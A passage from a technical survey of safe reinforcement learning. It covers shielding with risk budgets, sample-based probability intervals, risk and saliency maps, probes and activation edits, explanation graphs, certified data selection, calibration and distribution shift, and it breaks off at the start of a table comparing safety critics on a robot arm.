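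*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coin-toss problem by making the agent commit in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the limit on total risk. With each action, it declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The expected value of these budgets must not exceed its current budget, and a failed state counts as 1. In the coin-toss example, an agent that plans to take the fatal action on one side must assign that side a budget of 1 and the other side 0 before the toss.

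The budget also accounts for the first gamble when the agent reaches the second. The agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first gamble, its budget b in the second state must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.2, so b is at most 0.111. The second gamble requires a budget of 0.19, so the shield doesn't let the agent choose it with certainty, but the agent may still take it at random with a probability of about one in eight. If the agent had passed up the first gamble, it would still have its full budget and could take the second.

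### Estimating the probabilities from samples

Engineers rarely know the exact probability that a brake will slip. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate such probabilities by running a simulator many times from each state with each action. They then calculate an interval for each probability that probably contains the true value, and build the shield for the worst values in these intervals.

An example with the cart shows why they don't simply use the observed frequency. Suppose the true chance of a slip is 1%, and an engineer tests the brakes 50 times. There is a 61% chance that they never slip. A shield built on the observed frequency would then treat the state (4, 3) as free of risk. The 95% interval for 0 slips in 50 tests extends up to about 7%, which puts the worst-case risk of braking from (4, 3) at about 20%. A shield with a limit of 5% would keep the cart out of that state. After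 10,000 tests with 100 slips, the interval ends at about 1.2% and the worst-case risk falls to 3.6%, so the shield could allow it. (The published method needs wider intervals than these, because its 95% confidence applies to all the probabilities in the model together.)

Samples alone can't prove that something never happens, so the method assumes that the engineer knows either which outcomes are possible or the smallest probability any possible outcome can have. It also needs a simplified model with finitely many states and correct labels for the states that break the rule.

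Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The shields based on intervals met the required level of safety. Those based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but they often missed the required level with small and moderate numbers of samples. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit, and the agent couldn't start training.

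Each test of safety used only 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure, so the proof is stronger evidence for these shields than the tests are. But the proof applies only to the system that produced the samples. If the samples come from a simulator whose brakes slip less often than the real cart's, the guarantee does not cover the real cart.

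Building the model can require a very large number of failures, because the samples must include dangerous actions. With 20,000 samples per pair, the simulated cart would accelerate from (4, 3) into the barrier 20,000 times. These crashes do no damage in a simulator, but they rule out collecting the data this way on a real machine.

### Updating the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which no simulator is available and failures during data collection matter. Its method also assumes that the engineer knows which outcomes are possible. It estimates their probabilities from the agent's training and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses worst-case estimates to calculate each action's risk over the next 100 steps, and allows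 actions with a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

At first the shield has no data, so almost every action looks too risky and it relies on this fallback. In four of the five test environments, it could mostly apply the 5% threshold after one or two updates, or 1,000 to 2,000 episodes. The exception was an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the agent had to learn how another plane moves at random. Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In most environments, the agent failed about as often during training as one whose shield had the true probabilities from the start.

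The final policies still broke the safety rule in 0% to 8.3% of episodes. The highest rate, for the aircraft, exceeded the 5% threshold. The method gives no guarantee for whole runs, because its shield, like Tempest's, checks each action separately, and its default estimates have no stated confidence level.

The horizon also made a large difference in two of the environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the final policy's average reward and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

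| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no safer than no shield, but one that looked 100 steps ahead eliminated the failures. The danger presumably lies near the end of the road. If the 40% risk were spread evenly over the 100 steps, it would reach 32% within the first 75, and the 75-step shield would have blocked the road.

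In Gravity, lengthening the horizon steadily made the agent safer but lowered its reward. An unshielded agent earned 30.35 but failed in 99.2% of its episodes. An agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. Having to estimate the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of safety.

### The price of a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue it is unavoidable, because nobody can say which actions are safe in a state without knowing something about their effects. They add that the model can be much simpler than the world. The shield for their simulated car required only information about which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. This argument is convincing where a few simple facts determine safety, as with the car and the water tank. Choosing those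 facts still takes expertise, and Minigrid Safe automates that work only for its own grids.

Even a simplified model can be too large. A track with 100 positions and 20 speeds gives the cart 2,000 states, and adding a second cart raises that to 4 million. Tempest stores every state individually, which limits it to small worlds, and Pranger and Könighofer plan to switch to a more compact representation. The environments that Brorholt and colleagues used have at most 2,000 states. A coarser model has fewer states, but it has to allow for more outcomes in each one, so the shield blocks more safe actions.

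A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues note that such a shield doesn't distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does by taking a random action on 5% of its steps. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But ignoring the shield gives up part of its protection, and a cart that explores this way from (4, 3) still crashes about 10% of the time, even with a perfect model and brakes that never slip.

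The agent may also come to depend on its shield. If an agent at (4, 3) always tries to accelerate, and the shield always brakes instead but the reward is credited to accelerating, the agent learns that accelerating near a barrier earns a high reward. Without the shield, it would hit the barrier on the next step. Punishing the blocked action discourages this habit, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training with or without the punishment. The shield's model has to stay correct for as long as the machine is in use, so someone has to update it when the brakes wear.

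## What do pictures of learned risk reveal, and what do they leave out?

An engineer can compare the actions a shield permits with the rule it has to enforce, but a learned critic is a network of thousands of weights or more, with no such rule to check it against. Researchers therefore usually draw pictures to find out what it has learned. They colour maps by estimated danger, highlight the parts of an image that affect the network's output, decode quantities from its internal activity, or summarise the agent's behaviour in a diagram. These pictures have exposed errors, but people easily read too much into them.

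### One track, several maps

A risk map colours each position by a critic's output. Suppose an engineer draws the cart's track as a strip of cells and paints a cell red if the safety value there is zero or negative. At speed 1, the cart can brake to a standstill without moving another cell, so the strip has no red cells. At speed 3, every cell up to d = 3 is red, and at speed 11, every cell up to d = 55 is red, although the barrier is in the same place in all three strips.

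Each strip is a slice, meaning a picture that varies position and holds the rest of the state fixed. Someone who saw only the strip for speed 1 would think the whole track was safe. Merging the slices into one map causes other errors. At d = 2, the safety values for speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2, 1 and −1. They average 1, so a map of averages would show the cell as safe, although a cart that arrives there at speed 3 will crash. A map of the lowest values would show the cell as unsafe even for a parked cart. The slices hardly differ for a machine that stops quickly, which is why the constraint that Qadri and colleagues inferred for their agile car looked so much like the obstacle.

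*DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) maps learned collision risk for a small wheeled robot that moves among pedestrians in a simulated clinic. The researchers trained a navigation policy, froze it and recorded 50,000 episodes. From these, a second network learned to score the risk of a collision within the next 40 steps, or about 4 seconds, if the robot kept following the frozen policy. For one fixed scene, they coloured each possible robot position from green to red by its score, with a separate panel for each robot velocity. The colours changed with the robot's speed and direction, and nothing else differed between the panels, so the network must have learned more than how close the static obstacles are.

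A red position in these panels may lie outside the unavoidable-failure set, because the score reflects what the frozen policy would do and another policy might avoid the failure. Feng and colleagues trained one specifically to steer the robot out of high-risk states. A green position indicates little about what happens beyond the next four seconds. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the robot covers at most 0.88 metres in that time, so a wall further away should leave the score low even if the robot is driving straight at it.

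If the critic scores actions as well as states, each map also has to fix an action. The plots in *Recovery RL* show a critic's output across a floor plan for moving left, right, up and down. Directly above a wall, moving down looks more dangerous than moving up. The same cell could therefore look safe or dangerous on a map that doesn't state its action.

### What sets the colours

The width of the red area around a hazard depends partly on the discount factor. *Recovery RL* reports that with a higher discount factor, the estimated risk increased more gradually towards the obstacles and started to rise further away. If the cart coasts towards the barrier at one cell per step, a crash costs 1, and the map shows red wherever the cost critic's value is above 0.5, the red band is 6 cells wide with γ = 0.9 and 68 cells wide with γ = 0.99.

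The colour scale also affects how a risk map can be read. *Agent-Centric Risk Assessment* (2017) describes a system for finding risky regions in accident videos. Its risk maps use the highest risk found in each test dataset as the top of the scale. This makes frames from the same dataset comparable, whereas rescaling each frame separately would give even a harmless one a bright spot. But the brightest colour could stand for a risk of 0.9 in one dataset and 0.3 in another, so a viewer can't compare maps across datasets by eye.

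A diverging colour scale runs from one colour to another through a neutral middle. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one to colour a maze agent's activations because it brings out both high and low values. Such a scale suits a safety value if the middle is at zero, where the sign changes. A cost critic's output has no natural midpoint, so a change from green to red halfway up the scale reflects only the designer's choice.

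Even a score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability. Collisions are rare, so Feng and colleagues gave them extra weight in training. If collisions count w times as much as other outcomes and the true probability of a collision is p, a perfectly trained network outputs

wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With w = 9, for example, a true risk of 10% produces a score of 0.5. Feng and colleagues did not correct for this, and they describe their output as an uncalibrated score, not a collision probability or a safety certificate.

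The researchers chose the threshold for action separately, using recorded episodes kept out of training. The recovery policy takes over when the score reaches 0.634. They required the threshold to catch at least 90% of the dangerous cases and give at least half a second of warning on average. Among thresholds that met both requirements, they preferred those with fewer false alarms. The chosen threshold caught 90.0% of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 1.14% of the harmless ones. A line drawn on the map at 0.634 would therefore reflect this compromise. A designer who wanted to catch 99% of the dangerous cases would need a lower threshold, which would enlarge the area inside the line.

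### Cells the agent never visited

A network returns a number for any input, so a risk map drawn from it has no blank cells, even where the agent has no experience. If the cart never went faster than 4 during training, an engineer can still draw the slice for speed 11, and it will look as smooth as the others. If the estimates are stored in a table instead, the direction of the error is predictable, because places the agent never reached keep their starting values. When every cost estimate starts at zero, those places look safe.

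A map of visits helps to expose these cells. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn from camera images, includes heatmaps that show how often an agent was at each location. In one task, the agent must reach the bottom of a cave. The heatmaps show that an agent trained with PPO jumped straight down and accepted the damage from the fall, while an agent trained with a cost limit followed a winding path. The heatmaps contain no estimate of danger, and an empty cell could be one that the agent learned to avoid or one that it never discovered. But next to a risk map of the same floor, a heatmap would show which of the risk map's colours are based on experience.

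Slices become impractical when the state has many parts. Showing every combination of ten speeds and eight headings already takes 80 panels, and a walking robot has many joints. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, plotted danger over time instead. They logged about 600,000 steps of a simulated two-legged walker and grouped similar states into about 150,000 nodes, linked by the recorded transitions. A node counts as risky if it contains a fall, or if every recorded link from it leads to a risky node. About 900 nodes were risky. For each of three walkers of different quality, they then plotted the distance to the nearest risky node, apparently counted in links, at each moment of a run without a fall.

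This shows how close a walker comes to falling even when it stays upright. But "risky" here means only that the log contains no escape, though one may exist. Davoodi and Komeili found that when they made the nodes too small, runs rarely shared one. Every state in a failed run then looked doomed and every state in a successful run looked safe, whatever the walker could have done.

### Highlighted pixels

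When an agent acts on images, a saliency map can highlight the pixels that most affect its network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. An attribution map also shows whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

A saliency map that highlights the lava on the screen doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned that lava is dangerous. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

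Atrey and colleagues then tested a common claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Researchers had often said that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and a saliency map of an agent playing the game lit up around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the same highlights should have appeared around the new one, but they didn't. They didn't appear when the ball and paddle were mirrored as well.

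The test rules out the general claim, at least for this agent. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually makes them, but checking this would require tracking where it sends the ball. Atrey and colleagues' method is as useful as their result, because they moved objects in the game itself and so gave the network a proper game image. Blurring creates images that the game never produces, and the network's response to them may have little to do with how it plays. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses separately.

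The maze agent was trained to find a piece of cheese, but it learned to head for the top right corner whether or not the maze contained any cheese. In one maze, the saliency map was bright near the cheese, but the agent moved away from it, towards the corner. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent was using the corner as a stepping stone to the cheese. If so, an agent that started in the corner should have turned towards the cheese. When they tested this, the probability of it moving towards the cheese was below 10%. A bright hazard on a saliency map is ambiguous in the same way, because the map shows that the hazard affects the agent's output but not whether the agent will avoid it.

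### Making an agent blind to buzzsaws

Researchers can test a picture more directly by changing the network. A team did this with an agent that plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value output is roughly its estimated probability of completing the level. The team separated the activity of one hidden layer into a few features, gave each a colour, and showed where each feature raised or lowered the value. Different features responded to buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

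The pictures helped explain individual mistakes. At one point the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the crouching agent, dressed in grey-blue, for a buzzsaw. In another case, a moving enemy hid a real buzzsaw until the agent could no longer avoid it.

To test whether they had interpreted the features correctly, the researchers edited the network's weights by hand to suppress one feature at a time. If the buzzsaw feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws, suppressing it should cause more collisions with buzzsaws and leave other failures unchanged. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each type of object.

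| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature suppressed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature suppressed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Suppressing the buzzsaw feature made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. Suppressing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, probably because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than the pictures alone, because the researchers predicted which failures would increase before they counted them.

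The agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent after the edit. It failed 12.76% of levels because of them, whereas the original network failed 32.20% when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible. The network must therefore have other ways to detect a buzzsaw, which the picture didn't show. An engineer who monitored only the highlighted feature would miss these other ways.

The pictures also became much harder to read when the agent had trained on a small, fixed set of levels. With 100 training levels, two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable, depending on the rater and the training run. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, so they are only rough evidence. They are still a reason for caution about pictures of agents trained on a single map, because those agents' value estimates may depend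 on background details unrelated to danger.

### Present in the network, or used by it?

A probe is a small model trained to decode some quantity from another network's activations, the numbers that network computes between its input and its output. If a probe can decode the distance to a hazard, the network contains that information, but the agent may not act on it. Leike and colleagues' agents received their distance to the water as an input, so a probe of that input would have decoded it perfectly, but the agents ignored the distance. An agent can also stay safe without representing danger, for example by repeating a route that happens to avoid the lava.

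Sometimes a probe computes a quantity itself instead of reading it from the agent's representation. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a probe with a hidden layer to decode distances in a large maze. The probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect, whether it was given the goal's raw coordinates, a random transformation of them or a learned representation. In a fixed maze, a position determines its distance from everything else, so the probe can learn the distances from positions alone. A probe for distance to the water on a fixed island would have the same flaw.

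Rare hazards cause another problem. If 95% of states are safe, a probe that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this by calculating

(accuracy − majority)/(1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe with 96% accuracy would score only 0.2. The paper also describes a test of use, in which researchers edit the activations along the direction that the probe has found, check whether the agent's action changes as predicted, and compare the result with an edit of the same size in a random direction.

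In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined both safeguards in a study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the attempt ends, much as a cart can become unable to stop long before it crashes. For each square of the board, their probes decoded whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would next push a box off it and in which direction. The probes didn't directly decode whether the puzzle had become unsolvable.

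The probes were linear, so each could only compute weighted sums of the 32 activations for one square. They did far better than probes that used the raw board, which suggests that the agent, rather than the probes, had worked out its future moves. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some early arrows followed a blocked route, and later ones replaced it with a longer route that worked.

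To find out whether the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, along with a vector that pointed into the long one. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent then completed the level by the long route. Each of the three columns is the network layer where they made the edit.

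| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors worked much better than random ones of similar size, so the agent does act on the information that the probes decoded. Random vectors also often diverted the agent, so without this comparison, some of the effect of disturbing the network would have looked like evidence of a plan. To study danger in a similar way, researchers could decode which squares trap a box, edit that information, and check whether the agent starts to avoid a harmless square.

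### A map that couldn't steer the agent

Probes can also decode a map of the environment from a language model's activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model received the whole grid as text. From activations recorded just before the model began to reason, a probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of the cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but were much less reliable about walls.

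The maps still helped to explain the model's behaviour. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that some failures come from a poor map rather than a poor choice, similar to the case where GPT-5-mini miscounted its column and walked into lava. However, the walls in these grids do no damage, so the experiment can't show whether a model that represents walls vaguely would represent lava more precisely.

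Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by taking pairs of grids that required different moves and copying activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying them in a single layer changed none of the 456 moves they tested. Copying them in all layers always changed the move, but this replaces so much of the model's computation that it doesn't show what role the map plays. The probe can decode a map from the activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses that copy to choose its moves. The model may still use its map. The researchers think the information may be spread over several layers, in which case changing one would leave the others intact, as the CoinRun edit left other ways to detect a buzzsaw.

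### Is there a probe for hazard distance?

A literature search in October 2026 found no probe that decodes an agent's distance from a hazard, although a single search could have missed one. Arghal and colleagues decoded the number of steps to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. That might be accurate enough to plan a route, but the same error would make an estimate of the distance to nearby lava useless.

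Other probes decode related quantities. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes one that uses an agent's memory to determine whether its last action caused a collision, so it detects contact that has already happened. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes two probes for the distance between a robot's gripper and the object it is reaching for, one trained for distances below 15 centimetres and the other for longer ones. The short-range probe wasn't simply decoding the gripper's position, since position predicted nothing about distance in that range. A hazard probe could use the same design, because the last few centimetres matter most for safety.

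A convincing experiment on the cart would probe the network for the margin, d − v(v − 1)/2, because a probe that decodes d shows only that the network has kept its input. The researchers would also need to compare this probe with one trained on the raw inputs, since a probe with a hidden layer could calculate the margin from d and v itself. They could then edit the activations to encode a smaller margin and check whether the cart brakes earlier.

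### A graph for people

Most people who have to approve or supervise an agent won't inspect its activations. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives them a summary that combines estimates of danger with a diagram of what the agent does. The diagram builds on an earlier method, CAPS, which groups similar states into clusters, labels each cluster in English, and draws arrows between clusters for the agent's actions, with the probability of each transition. For a finished policy, xSRL trains two critics, one to estimate future reward and one to estimate future cost, and adds their average values to each cluster. If the agent has a separate safety policy, each arrow also shows whether that policy or the task policy usually chooses the action.

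Averaging over a cluster can hide the same differences as averaging over slices, for example when a cluster combines a cart that can still stop with one that can't.

Shefin and colleagues measured how well the graphs matched five versions of an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The graph showed the action the agent actually took in 63% of steps for an unmodified agent and in about a third of steps for agents with added safety methods. The error in the risk values, scaled to make the agents comparable, ranged from 33% to 63%. The paper's introduction gives the error as less than 33.5%, but that is true of only one of the five agents. The measurement compares the graph with the critic rather than with actual collisions, so a graph could match the critic perfectly even if the critic was wrong about the risk.

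The risk values helped the researchers find weak points. They used the graph to select high-risk states and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. At an attack rate of 50%, this reduced the agent's safety score by about 72%. Attacking randomly chosen states at the same rate would show how much of this drop came from using the graph to select states. The researchers then used the risk critic to trigger a safety policy, which made the agent much safer under the graph-guided attack.

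To test whether people understood the explanations, Shefin and colleagues divided 270 participants into nine groups of 30. Each group received one of three explanations: the critics' values at selected steps, the CAPS graph, or the xSRL graph. Each group also saw an agent with one of three safety methods, AdvExRL, Recovery RL or SQRL. The participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with the safety method and one without. All figures in the table are percentages.

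| Explanation | Correct answers, no safety method | Correct answers, with safety method | Chose the safer agent: AdvExRL | Chose the safer agent: Recovery RL | Chose the safer agent: SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values at selected steps | 48.1 | 68.9 | 40.0 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| CAPS graph | 60.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| xSRL graph | 60.4 | 77.4 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

People answered more questions correctly with either graph than with the values alone. Adding risk values to the graph made no difference for agents without a safety method, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. For agents with a safety method, the xSRL graph scored 3.7 percentage points higher than the CAPS graph, but the size of this lead is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It gives the CAPS graph an overall score of 73.7%, but its separate scores for the three safety methods average 64.5%,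 which would make the lead 12.9 points. When people chose between the two AdvExRL agents, 25 of 30 chose correctly with the CAPS graph and 21 of 30 with xSRL, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best, but the study can't show how much any explanation helped, because no group saw the videos without one. Every participant had watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with the safety method. Someone could have picked the safer agent from the videos alone.

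## How can a learned risk estimate be tested?

A picture of learned risk can be no more accurate than the critic that produced it. To test the critic, an engineer needs to compare its estimates with something else. The easiest comparison is with a second critic trained in the same way, and the most demanding is with a large random sample of actual runs.

### Agreement between training runs

A neural network starts training from random weights, so two critics can learn different things from the same data. If they disagree about which states are dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. Two critics that learned Fisac and colleagues' discounted safety value with γ = 0.9 would both rate the cart at (55, 11) as safe, although it can no longer stop.

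Accuracy on held-out data, which the network didn't see in training, is a somewhat stronger test. But Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, describe a task on which an estimate did extremely well on both tests and the resulting policy was still unsafe. Their agents learn offline, which means that they learn from recorded runs and never act in the environment during training. The method has three steps:

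1. A network learns a safety score for each state from pairs of short clips. A label says which clip in each pair is safer.
2. The program averages the scores over each recorded run and keeps the runs with the highest averages.
3. A new policy learns to imitate those runs, a technique called behaviour cloning.

On Swimmer, where a simulated swimming robot has to stay within a speed limit, the network ordered 99.6% of the held-out pairs correctly. Networks trained from different random starts ranked individual steps with a correlation of 0.99, the highest of the nine tasks in the analysis. Yet the final policies had an average cost of 58.9, almost three times the limit of 20. On PointGoal2, which had the lowest correlation at 0.79, the average cost was 20.8, below the limit of 25.

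The accuracy figure comes from an easy test, because Haroon and Fleming drew the held-out clips from the safest and most dangerous quarters of the data and left out the borderline cases. But the scores are probably not the main problem, since a larger selection based on the same kind of score produced policies with an average cost of 14.6. Imitation itself seems to go wrong on this task, as even policies that imitated only runs within the limit had an average cost of 36.8.

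The average of 58.9 is also very uncertain. It comes from five training runs and has a 95% interval of ±62, so one or two bad runs may account for most of the excess. The two tests are still inadequate, since neither indicated that such runs were possible. An accurate estimate of which recorded runs are safe doesn't show that a policy trained on them will be safe.

### A guarantee about the training data

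Haroon and Fleming offer a guarantee for the selected runs, but not for the policy that imitates them. They pick 200 recorded runs at random and label each one as within the cost limit or over it. The program first tests the 15% of runs with the highest scores, which include about 30 of the labelled ones. It calculates the probability of finding so few unsafe runs among the labelled ones if more than 25% of the selection were unsafe. If that probability is at most 10%, the program certifies the selection and tests a larger one. It stops at the first selection that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

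With 30 labels, a selection passes if at most four of the runs are unsafe. If the true share were 25%, the chance of finding four or fewer would be just under 10%. In general, the guarantee is

Pr[the program certifies a selection and more than α of it is unsafe] ≤ δ,

with α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1 here.

The proof assumes that the 200 runs were drawn uniformly at random from the recordings, that their labels are correct, and that the scores and candidate selections were fixed before the draw. It doesn't assume that the scores are accurate. If they are inaccurate, the selections will contain too many unsafe runs and will usually fail the test.

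The 10% limits how often the program issues a wrong certificate across all random draws, including draws where it issues none, so the chance that a given certificate is wrong can be much higher. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, even the strictest selection was more than 25% unsafe. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw many times, the program issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The guarantee held only because certificates were rare, so anyone who receives one also needs to know how often the program would issue one.

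Only four of the fifteen main tasks received a certificate. For the others, including Swimmer, the program used a cautious selection without a guarantee. Swimmer's selection was 14.5% unsafe, well below the 25% maximum. A certificate would therefore have been correct, but the policies would still have broken the cost limit.

### Calibration

A risk estimate is calibrated if it matches how often failures occur. Of the states it gives a 10% risk, about 10% should end in failure. To check this, a researcher groups states by predicted risk, runs the policy from each state, and compares each group's failure rate with its predicted risk. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

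The result depends on the policy and the horizon. A cart that coasts from (5, 1) reaches the barrier on the fifth step, so its risk is 100% over five steps and 0% over four. If it brakes, the risk is 0% over any horizon. The agent must also follow the stated policy throughout the test. If a recovery policy takes over whenever the estimate is high, it will prevent many of the predicted failures, and correct warnings will look like false alarms.

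Some scores, such as a discounted cost or Feng and colleagues' collision score, can't pass this test because they aren't probabilities.

A good calibration result rules out a general tendency to overstate or understate risk, but estimates can be right on average and still badly wrong for the rare dangerous states. Suppose a test contains 10,000 states and the agent fails from 200 of them. A critic that gives every state a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which states are more dangerous. A second critic gives a 100% risk to half of the 200 dangerous states and 0% to everything else. It rates the other 100 dangerous states as perfectly safe, yet it is right about 99% of all states. Its calibration error is only one percentage point, because about 1% of the 9,900 states it rates at 0% end in failure.

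Counting missed dangers and false alarms separately shows this. The second critic misses 50% of the dangers and raises no false alarms. A missed danger can wreck the machine, while a false alarm usually just slows it down, so a score that combines the two errors can improve while the agent becomes less safe.

Miss rates are hard to measure because only failures count towards them. If a test contains ten failures, a critic with a true miss rate of 30% has a 15% chance of missing at most one. Researchers therefore need either a very large test or extra runs that start in dangerous states. If they add such runs, they have to correct for them before checking calibration, because failures will be more common in the test than in normal use.

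### New layouts

All these tests can use the same environment as training, so an agent that has memorised its surroundings may pass them. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested agents on grids they had never seen. Each 5-by-5 grid had one lava cell and one goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, entering the lava lost 1, and episodes lasted at most 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent could see only the 3-by-3 area around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

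Even after training on 1,000 grids, ordinary DQNs still walked into lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies:

- An ensemble of nine DQNs, each trained from a different random start, averages its Q-values before it picks an action. In one example, a single network would have walked into the lava, but the average of the nine favoured a safe move.
- A blocker, which is a separate network, estimates the probability that an action leads straight into lava. If the probability is above a threshold, the agent tries its next-best action. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

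Both remedies reduced the share of new grids in which the agent ended up in lava, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker solved fewer new grids than plain DQNs. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms. They count an episode that the blocker ends as unsolved but not as a catastrophe, so a blocker that rejected every action would score zero catastrophes.

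In a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle, an ensemble of five agents trained on 10 to 200 levels fell about as often on new levels as a single agent. On the grids, the fatal action comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun an agent can't change course in the air, so a bad jump makes failure unavoidable several steps before it lands.

The ensemble was still useful as a warning. In a test on 1,000 levels, disagreement between the five agents' value estimates helped predict a fall on the next step when the agents had trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predicting a fall within ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

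New layouts are only one kind of change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in where the agent starts, how the environment behaves, what earns reward and what the agent observes. In its grid-world examples, obstacles start to move, or the agent's view shifts by one cell. An agent that can handle lava in a new place may fail both tests.

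### Safety critics on a real robot

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured how well safety critics work when distracting objects are added and the cable layout changes. In their task, a robot arm has to plug in a USB connector while avoiding parts of a motherboard and excessive force.

The researchers compared four kinds of critic. The simplest gives one risk estimate, as in *Learning to be Safe*. The dropout critic runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and the ensemble uses several networks. In both, a large spread between the estimates indicates uncertainty. SEVI's critic estimates the risk and its uncertainty in a single pass. The table shows the percentage of unsafe runs that each critic missed and the percentage of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

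| Critic | Missed dangers: familiar | Missed dangers: changed | False alarms: familiar | False alarms: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
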